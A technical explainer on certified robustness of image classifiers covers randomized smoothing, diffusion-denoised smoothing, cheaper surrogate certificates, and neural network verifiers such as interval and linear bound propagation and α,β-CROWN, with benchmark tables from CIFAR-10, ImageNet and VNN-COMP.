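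Let f, the base classifier, be any program that assigns a class to an input. Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, with an independent draw for every number in the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + z) = c).

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first certificate for a classifier of this kind, using inequalities from research on data privacy. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius provable from the vote shares alone.

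### The certified radius

Suppose f returns class A on a noisy copy of x with probability pA, and every other class has a probability of at most pB. If pA is larger than pB, g returns A for every input whose distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into the matching t. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. The theorem holds for any f, including networks of any size and design.

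All the other classes together have probability 1 − pA, so pB can be at most 1 − pA. Putting that value into the formula gives the version that most programs use:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With σ = 0.5 and pA at least 0.99, the simplified formula gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The full formula gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. In this example, it would give 1.35 if no rival class had a probability above 0.001. The simplified formula also gives no certificate when pA is below one half, whereas the full formula still gives a radius of 0.26 for pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1.

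### Why the theorem holds

Let p(x) be the probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy of x. The proof relies on the fact that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in x for any f.

Moving the input from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Let S be the set of inputs that f assigns to A. The cloud around x puts probability p on S, and S can otherwise have any shape, so the proof looks for the shape that loses the most probability in the shift. At a point y, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is

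exp(δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst S therefore consists of the points with the lowest ratios, with just enough of them to have probability p under the original cloud. Those points fill a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other set with the same p would replace some of them with points that have a higher ratio, so it would lose less probability when the cloud shifts by δ. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

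For a half-space, only the noise along the direction of δ matters, and that is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The boundary must lie at σΦ⁻¹(p) from x along this direction to cut off probability p. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and the probability on S becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). No f can do worse than this, so

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ.

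Exchanging the roles of x and x + δ gives the same limit on an increase, which proves the Lipschitz constant.

The last step applies the margin argument for Lipschitz networks, using Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability as its score. Each score changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so A's lead shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit. Dividing the lead at x, Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), by 2/σ gives R. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a perturbation of length 1 can reduce A's probability to as low as Φ(2.326 − 2), or 63%. At a length of 1.16, it can fall to 50%.

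The half-space also shows why nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version g changes its prediction under that perturbation. If f is linear, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. If f is a neural network, the distance to g's decision boundary is usually greater than R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%, so R was at least half the true distance for at least 53% of these images.

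The formula does not include the number of pixels either, although the noise vector gets longer as pixels are added. On a 224 × 224 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. A higher-resolution image of the same scene stays recognisable under stronger noise because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so σ and the radius can increase with resolution.

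### From votes to a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so a program has to estimate it by sampling. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues published, and that most later work uses, has four steps:

1. Run f on a small sample of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the class with the most votes as the candidate A.
2. Run f on a second, much larger sample, such as 100,000 copies, and count the votes for A.
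3. Compute a lower bound on pA from this count. The bound may exceed the true pA with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The second sample has to be new because the winning class's count in the first is probably a little high by chance, so reusing that count would overstate pA. Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest value of pA at which a count at least as high as the one observed has probability α.

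Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for A. The lower bound on pA is then about 0.989, which gives a radius of 1.145 when σ = 0.5, slightly less than the 1.163 for a pA of exactly 0.99. If 990 of 1,000 copies vote for A, the share is the same but the bound is lower, so the radius is only about 0.99.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), because at that value of pA a unanimous vote has probability exactly α. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. The procedure can't certify a larger radius even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and is therefore robust at any distance. With 10,000 votes the limit is 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop to zero at a fixed point for each noise level.

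The failure probability α comes from the random noise, not the choice of input. For any given input, a run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius within which g can change its answer. Over a test set of 10,000 images, the expected number of such false certificates is at most ten, which could raise certified accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. These limits assume one run per input. Certifying an image ten times and keeping the largest radius raises the failure probability for that image to up to 1%.

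### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to g. The base network f may misclassify the clean image even when g classifies it correctly, and an attacker may be able to fool f with a tiny change. If a system certifies with smoothing but then answers with a single run of f, its answers are not certified.

A deployed system also can't compute g exactly, so it uses a second sampling procedure to make predictions. It collects votes and tests whether the top class's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If so, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the top class, which differs from g(x) with probability at most α. This takes far fewer votes than a certificate. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker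 who stays just inside the certified radius may still bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, but can very rarely make it return a class other than the certified one.

### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly, and ordinary networks do not. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) applied standard smoothing with σ = 0.5 to networks trained on clean images. Even at radius 0, certified accuracy was 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Adding noise to the training images raised these figures to 63.4% and 56.5%.

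Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with this noise augmentation, which is the simplest training method. A larger σ allows certification at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while σ = 1 gave 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.

Later methods train more directly for a large majority. SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues published in 2019, is adversarial training applied to the smoothed classifier: it looks for perturbations that change the vote and trains f on them. MACER (Zhai and colleagues, 2020) needs no attacks and includes the certified radius itself in the training objective. Jeong and Shin's consistency loss, also from 2020, rewards agreement between noisy copies. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write it as

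λ·E[KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x + z))] + η·H(f̄(x)),

where f(x + z) now stands for the class probabilities on one noisy copy and f̄(x) for their average over the noise. The KL term measures how far a single copy departs from the average. The entropy H is high when the average is spread over several classes. The loss is therefore low only if the copies agree and favour one class clearly, and λ and η weight these two aims.

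### Removing the noise first

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and denoises the noisy copies before classifying them. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser to do this in 2020. The denoiser and classifier together form a new base classifier, so the theorem still applies. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that a diffusion model can serve as the denoiser with no extra training. Such a model can already estimate the noise in an image, because it does so at every step of generating one.

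A diffusion model works with images of the form √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·(noise of standard deviation 1), where ᾱ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the share of noise grows. The program finds the step at which √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) equals σ, which for σ = 0.5 is the step with ᾱ = 0.8. It multiplies the noisy copy by √ᾱ to match the images at that step, and the model estimates the noise. The program then subtracts the whole estimate at once and passes the result to the classifier.

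The denoised image is the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate, so heavier noise leaves larger errors. The denoiser may also add details that belong to another class. Carlini and colleagues reduced this problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, went further and searched for the most damaging noise. They draw random noise, change it by one gradient step that increases the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the resulting image. The table shows the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 that they report for several methods.

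| Method (CIFAR-10) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| MACER | 71.0% | 59.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Consistency loss | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| Diffusion denoising, unmodified classifier | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
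| Diffusion denoising, training on the worst noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 images with 10,000 votes each. Their method leads at radii 0.75 and 1, but SmoothAdv, from 2019, still leads at the two smaller radii. All the networks in the table are ResNet-110s, which are modest classifiers, and a stronger classifier makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues measured 57.0% at radius 0.5 with an unmodified vision transformer of 87 million parameters behind the denoiser, compared with 45.2% in the table.

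Removing the noise in many small steps should give sharper pictures than removing it all at once, but each step that consults the original image again gives an attacker another chance to affect the result. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) limits this with a budget, an idea taken from privacy research. Looking at the image several times through noise of levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on counts as one look at level σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of the 1/σᵢ². For example, two looks at noise 0.71 use as much of the budget as one look at 0.5. The program stops consulting the image when the budget runs out, and the usual radius formula then holds for the whole process. On 250 ImageNet images, the method raised certified accuracy at radius 0 from 26.8% to 32.0% under very strong noise (σ = 2). At σ = 1, denoising in a single step was better, with 62.0% against 60.4%.

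### A noise level for each input

Every method so far fixes σ in advance, although the best value varies from image to image. Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate, because an attacker might change the input so that the program chooses a different σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier whose classes are the permitted noise levels. The program certifies the choice of σ in the usual way, certifies the prediction at that σ, and returns the smaller of the two radii. Each certification fails with probability at most 0.0005, so the probability that either fails is at most the usual 0.001.

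On ImageNet, when the method could choose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2. These figures are higher than those of the previous method of this kind at every radius except 2. An unmodified classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but it certified nothing at radius 2 because it cannot certify beyond 1.6. Fixing σ at 1 gave 24.0% at radius 2. On this dataset, the method therefore provides a single classifier that works at all four radii, but its certified accuracy is 1.2 to 7.0 points below these fixed-σ results.

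### Results on ImageNet, and the deterministic alternative

The next table compares these results with the deterministic certificate of LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network at radius 1. The rows for diffusion denoising with and without fine-tuning come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Method (ImageNet) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | – | 19% | 12% |
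| Diffusion denoising, unmodified classifier | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Noise level chosen per input (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |
| Training on the worst noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| LipNeXt, deterministic | – | 22.4% | – | – | – |

For every smoothing method except that of Sun and colleagues, the row shows the best result at each radius among classifiers with different noise levels. The 74%, 64% and 56% of Hedayatnia and colleagues come from a network with 79% clean accuracy, and their figures at radius 2 and above come from one with 68% clean accuracy.

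The test samples are small. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues only 100. A result of 64% on 100 images has a 95% margin of error of about nine points, and its lead over the fine-tuned classifier at radius 1 is five images. But the lead over LipNeXt is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of that lead comes from smoothing's ability to use networks that don't have to satisfy any constraint. The best smoothing results rely on a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier, while LipNeXt has to learn everything within its Lipschitz bound. Pretraining doesn't fully explain the lead, because the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained with noisy images in 2019 is also well ahead of LipNeXt at radius 1. Smoothing also leads on ImageNet at a small radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh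 and Bojchevski, 2026) measured 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet at radius 0.14, and LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at practically the same radius.

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than the smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), but lower at 108/255 (0.42). At the smaller radius, LipNeXt's best result is 81.7%, and the smoothed classifier cannot match it because its certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 75.2%. At the larger radius, LipNeXt certifies 55.8%, while the smoothed classifier certifies 62.8% even at 0.5.

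Lin and colleagues list a much higher figure than any of these for UCAN, 74.0% at radius 1 on CIFAR-10. UCAN, a 2025 method, adds different amounts of noise to different pixels, so its certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid depends on the pixel with the least noise. The 74.0% is comparable with the other figures only if "radius 1" means the radius of that ball.

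A deterministic certificate has no failure probability, takes one run of the network and covers the network that the system runs. A smoothing certificate holds with 99.9% probability per input and takes thousands of runs, and every later prediction also requires repeated sampling. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.

### Cutting the cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, using 100,000 votes per image on one graphics processor. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours. A diffusion model adds computation to every vote. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds for 10,000 votes on a newer processor, and 23 seconds when they also had to certify the noise level.

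Some methods speed up certification without weakening the guarantee. Voracek's 2024 method checks the votes as they come in and stops once the evidence is sufficient, using bounds that remain valid under repeated checks. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this reduced the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) replaces the diffusion model with something lighter and runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based smoothing, but it certifies fewer images on ImageNet.

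Larger reductions in computation require a different guarantee. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. Its predictions are sometimes too high, so they measure its errors on a separate calibration set and subtract a fixed safety margin from every prediction. With 1,000 calibration images and the settings of their main experiments, the margin would be the 752nd smallest of the 1,000 errors. On four datasets, certified accuracy at radius 0 stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of standard smoothing with 10,000 votes. Producing the surrogate's training data takes a lot of computation, so the method reduces the total only after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs have been certified.

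The resulting guarantee holds on average over inputs. In the main experiments, the radius may be too large for up to 25% of inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration images. For comparison, Park and colleagues gave standard smoothing the same 25% allowance instead of the usual 0.1%, and also tested stricter settings down to 1%. But for standard smoothing the allowance applies to each input separately, whereas the surrogate can be wrong about one kind of image every time. An image altered by an attacker is also not a random draw from the source of the calibration images. The guarantee covers g around a clean input, but the system answers with the surrogate, and the proof does not rule out attacks that fool the surrogate itself.

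Zargarbashi and colleagues account for altered inputs explicitly. Their system runs a test that takes little compute on one noisy copy, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and approves the prediction if the input passes. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass after an attacker has changed their prediction. To guarantee this for attacks up to radius r, one version tunes the threshold on clean images to a stricter rate, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). This is the worst-case formula from the proof of the smoothing theorem, and it gives 2.7% for r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5.

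On ImageNet, the test approved 56% of inputs at that radius using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class by majority vote. Standard smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs per image. The 5% applies to all inputs, approved or not, so if a system approves 56% of them, up to one approval in eleven could be false.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues propose, loses the guarantee, although they describe it as formally certified. It runs the network once, treats it as approximately linear around the input, and calculates how noise would spread through that approximation. The result is a simple probability distribution over the classes. The program draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes almost no computation, and uses them to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small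 hobby computer, the time for one network falls from 691 seconds to 1.4.

The bound accounts for the error from using a limited number of samples, but not for the error of the linear approximation. The approximation is accurate for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues report that for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real sampling gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0 and zero at radius 1, while the approximation gave 85.4% and 75.2%. A positive radius requires f to return the predicted class on more than half of all noisy copies, and real sampling could confirm this for the correct class on only 8.4% of the images. So for most of the images that the method counts as certified, the supposed lower bound on pA is higher than pA.

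## How do verifiers prove robustness for a given network?

A verifier analyses a trained network as it is, without adding noise or constraining the layers. For a given input and radius, it proves robustness, finds a counterexample, or returns no answer because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time, but an incomplete one is usually much faster.

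A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. The hidden layer comes from *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018):

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Let the margin of class A over class B be m(x) = 1 − z₁ − z₂. At the input (0, 0) the margin is 1, so the network predicts A. The prediction remains A as long as z₁ + z₂ is below 1.

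### Searching the linear regions

A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Within any region where the same neurons are active, the network is a linear function. In the example, the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 divide the plane into four regions. Where both neurons are active, the margin is m = 1 − 2x₁, which reaches zero at x₁ = 0.5, and the nearest such point to the origin is (0.5, 0). Where only one neuron is active, the boundary is at least 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 from the origin. Where neither is active, the margin is always 1. The exact robust radius is therefore 0.5.

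A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up going through all of them. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and all known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. Their solver, *Reluplex* (2017), tries to delay splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. It keeps a value for every neuron, repairs the ReLU constraints that these values violate, and splits a neuron only when repairs fail.

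Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, whose networks have 300 neurons each. Some of the original queries took days, and some never finished. Three verifiers now answer all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

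Most complete verifiers use solvers for linear constraints, which suit boxes better than l2 balls. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the l2 distance from x to a flat boundary w·x + b = 0, which is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ and takes one dot product to compute. The program starts in the region that contains x and lists the boundaries where a neuron switches and those where two classes tie. It discards every boundary farther than ε from x, crosses each remaining neuron boundary into the next region, and repeats the procedure there. If it runs out of regions without finding a class boundary within ε, the input is robust.

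When the program meets such a class boundary, it checks the nearest point on it. If the network gives that point a different class, or a tie, the input is not robust. Otherwise the point lies outside the region where the formula for that boundary holds, and the program returns "unknown". The basic method is therefore sound but incomplete. A slower variant is complete because it passes the doubtful regions to a linear-programming solver. In the example, the program proves robustness at ε = 0.45, because every class boundary is farther away than that. At ε = 0.6, it finds the tie at (0.5, 0).

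Fromherz and colleagues tested their verifier on 100 MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. For a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, the median time was 0.03 seconds. The verifier proved 87 inputs robust and 6 non-robust, returned "unknown" for 6, and exceeded the 60-second limit on 1. GeoCert, an exact l2 method, took a median of 4.8 seconds and ran out of time on 26 inputs. With 40 neurons per layer, the median time for Fromherz and colleagues' verifier rose from 0.03 to 3.1 seconds, and it ran out of time on 27 inputs.

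A network's training made a larger difference than its size. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the program took only 0.29 seconds per image and left 1 of the 100 images undecided. Training had pushed the network's class and neuron boundaries away from the training images, so the program had few regions to search.

### Bounding the output

Incomplete verifiers avoid the search by computing limits on the network's output anywhere in the ball. The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. It takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network, but it assumes that all the neurons in a layer can reach their limits at once.

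The shape of the ball matters in the first layer. Over an l2 ball around x₀, the lowest value of a linear function a·x + b is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₂,

because the most damaging perturbation points in the direction −a. Under the l∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single number, the ball is a box and the last term becomes ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a. The norm applied to a is called the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of l∞ is l1.

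In the example, each neuron's weight vector has an l2 norm of √2 and an l1 norm of 2. Over the l2 ball, the input to each neuron therefore stays between −1.41ε and 1.41ε. A plain interval analysis can only start from a box, so it replaces the ball with the smallest box around it, which widens the limits to −2ε and 2ε. This gives an upper bound of 4ε on z₁ + z₂ and a certified radius of 0.25. Using the l2 limits in the first layer raises the radius to 0.35.

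Replacing the l2 ball with a box that encloses it loosens the bounds much more on images. If a neuron weights n input values equally, the l1 norm of its weights, which determines the bound for the box, is √n times the l2 norm, which determines the bound for the ball. This factor is 55 for a neuron that reads a whole CIFAR-10 image and 388 for one that reads a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. At radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the box lets every colour value change by 36 levels at once, while the ball allows at most 0.65 of a level if all values change equally.

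Intervals still give too high a total when the first layer uses the correct norm. The two neurons in the example cannot both receive 1.41ε, because one needs the input to move along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Linear bound propagation, the method behind the verifier CROWN, keeps track of such dependencies. If a neuron's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose its output z:

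αy ≤ z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The program substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a bound on the margin that is linear in the original input. It then applies the dual-norm formula to this bound, which therefore takes the shape of the l2 ball into account across every layer.

In the example, l = −√2ε and u = √2ε, so each z is at most (y + √2ε)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + √2ε. Inside the ball x₁ is at most ε, so z₁ + z₂ is at most 2.41ε and the certified radius is 0.41.

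A tighter method uses quadratic constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues note that z = ReLU(y) is equivalent to the three conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. They treat every product of two variables as a new variable, collect these in a matrix and require the matrix to be positive semidefinite. All true products satisfy this convex condition, and the result is a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. This relaxation links the neurons to one another. In the example, y₁² + y₂² equals 2(x₁² + x₂²), so it cannot exceed 2ε². This bound lets the relaxation find the exact radius.

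| Certified radius in the example | Ball replaced by a box | l2 ball used directly |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Linear bounds | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Exact answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The product of layer norms also gives 0.50 here, because the first weight matrix is a scalar multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than those from a global Lipschitz constant.

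Raghunathan and colleagues tested their semidefinite relaxation on an adversarially trained MNIST network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. An attack caused errors on 9% of the images. The semidefinite relaxation failed to certify 18%, and the linear-programming relaxation could not certify any. But Li and colleagues found that semidefinite verification of a network with around a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day per input, and they recommend other methods for now.

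### Splitting where the bounds are too loose

Branch and bound combines fast bounds with a complete search. The program first computes bounds for the whole ball. If these are inconclusive, it picks a neuron, treats its active and inactive cases as separate problems, and computes new bounds for each. Fixing a neuron's state removes the error caused by enclosing its output between two lines. If the program has to split every neuron, only linear pieces remain and the answer is exact.

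At ε = 0.45, linear bounds for the example allow z₁ + z₂ to reach 1.09, which is too high to prove robustness. The program therefore splits the first neuron into two cases, inactive and active. If it is inactive, the total is at most 0.64, which settles that case. If it is active, the bound is 1.03, still slightly too high, so the program splits the second neuron as well. The total is then at most 0.64 with the second neuron inactive and 0.90 with it active. This proves robustness at 0.45 with three cases instead of four, because the first case covered two regions. In a large network, a good bound can settle a very large number of regions at once.

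α,β-CROWN is the best-known verifier of this type. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions from each split into the bound calculation. The program runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor and adds further linear constraints, known as cutting planes, to rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. Li and colleagues observe that this kind of branch and bound works better for l∞, while searching region by region works better for l2.

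### How large a network can be

The VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on equally priced hardware, with a time limit for each query. α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

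The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, but the perturbations ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, so the result does not show that networks of this size can generally be verified. The results for residual networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in 200 classes, are more informative. These networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed the images that simple linear bounds could certify. With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet queries.

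Even tiny transformers remain difficult to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. However, the benchmark leaves out nearly all images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely expose a false proof caused by a bug or rounding error.

Whenever Ladner and colleagues give a norm for the perturbed images in a benchmark, it is l∞. Most of the other benchmarks also specify a separate range for each input. None of their benchmark descriptions mentions an l2 ball. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's specification language, supports nonlinear operations, so future benchmarks could probably include l2 balls.

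### Training with the bounds

Ordinary networks are hard to verify, so researchers train networks to have tight bounds. Ideally, training would minimise the loss at the worst point in the ball, but this is too hard to compute. An attack gives a lower bound on this worst-case loss, and a sound verification method gives an upper bound. IBP training minimises an upper bound computed by applying cross-entropy to the lowest margins that interval bounds allow. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear bound for the output, then gradually shifts to intervals alone during training.

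In practice, training with loose interval bounds usually produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training with intervals makes the network's own interval bounds tighter. However, pure IBP regularises too strongly, which lowers clean accuracy.

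Newer methods therefore mix attacks with bounds. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example. MTL-IBP uses the weighted average (1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss. Such a mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to certify the trained network separately.

AD-CERT, the method that Melis and colleagues propose, replaces the attack loss with a comparison to a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design:

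(1 − α) KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x_adv) + α × IBP loss.

The KL term measures the difference between the student's class probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the clean image. An attack loss with hard labels keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. The teacher was impractical to certify, since α,β-CROWN could not verify it on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

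All results in the next table are for l∞ perturbations. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The last row shows networks that the organisers of one VNN-COMP benchmark trained with MTL-IBP. For each column, it reports the better of two network widths.

| Method (l∞) | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5%, 56.0% | 48.5%, 35.3% | 26.8%, 19.8% |
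| MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 54.3%, 35.4% | 36.0%, 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6%, 64.6% | 55.1%, 35.5% | 43.8%, 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2%, 65.1% | 53.7%, 35.8% | 40.1%, 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 25.7%, 18.2% |
| MTL-IBP (VNN-COMP) | 83.5%, 66.0% | 57.2%, 35.5% | 41.9%, 28.4% |

AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by at most half a point. CC-DIST also uses a teacher but compares internal features instead of class probabilities. When Melis and colleagues retrained both with the same teacher and settings, the gap at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points, but CC-DIST then did much worse than in its original paper. The MTL-IBP networks from VNN-COMP have since overtaken AD-CERT in two of the three columns, so careful tuning seems to matter about as much as the choice of loss. SortNet, a network that is 1-Lipschitz under l∞, has the best result at 8/255.

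Most certified training targets l∞ because an l∞ ball is a box, so intervals represent the input set exactly. Linear constraints also describe this box easily, while an l2 ball needs a quadratic constraint. For l2, orthogonal layers provide an alternative that takes little compute and has no equally simple counterpart for l∞.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing | Verification |
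|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, for the network itself | Usually 99.9% per input, for the smoothed classifier | Certain, for the network itself |
| Cost of a certificate | One run | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs | A few runs for intervals; seconds to hours for a complete search |
| Cost of a later prediction | One run | Often 100 runs or more | One run |
| Demands on the network | A small, known Lipschitz constant for every layer | Accuracy on noisy inputs | Moderate size, supported layers and usually special training |
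| Main norm | l2 | l2 | l∞ |

"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic and a correct program. Only verification can also return a counterexample, which shows a developer that certification failed because the network is not robust, and not because the proof was too loose.

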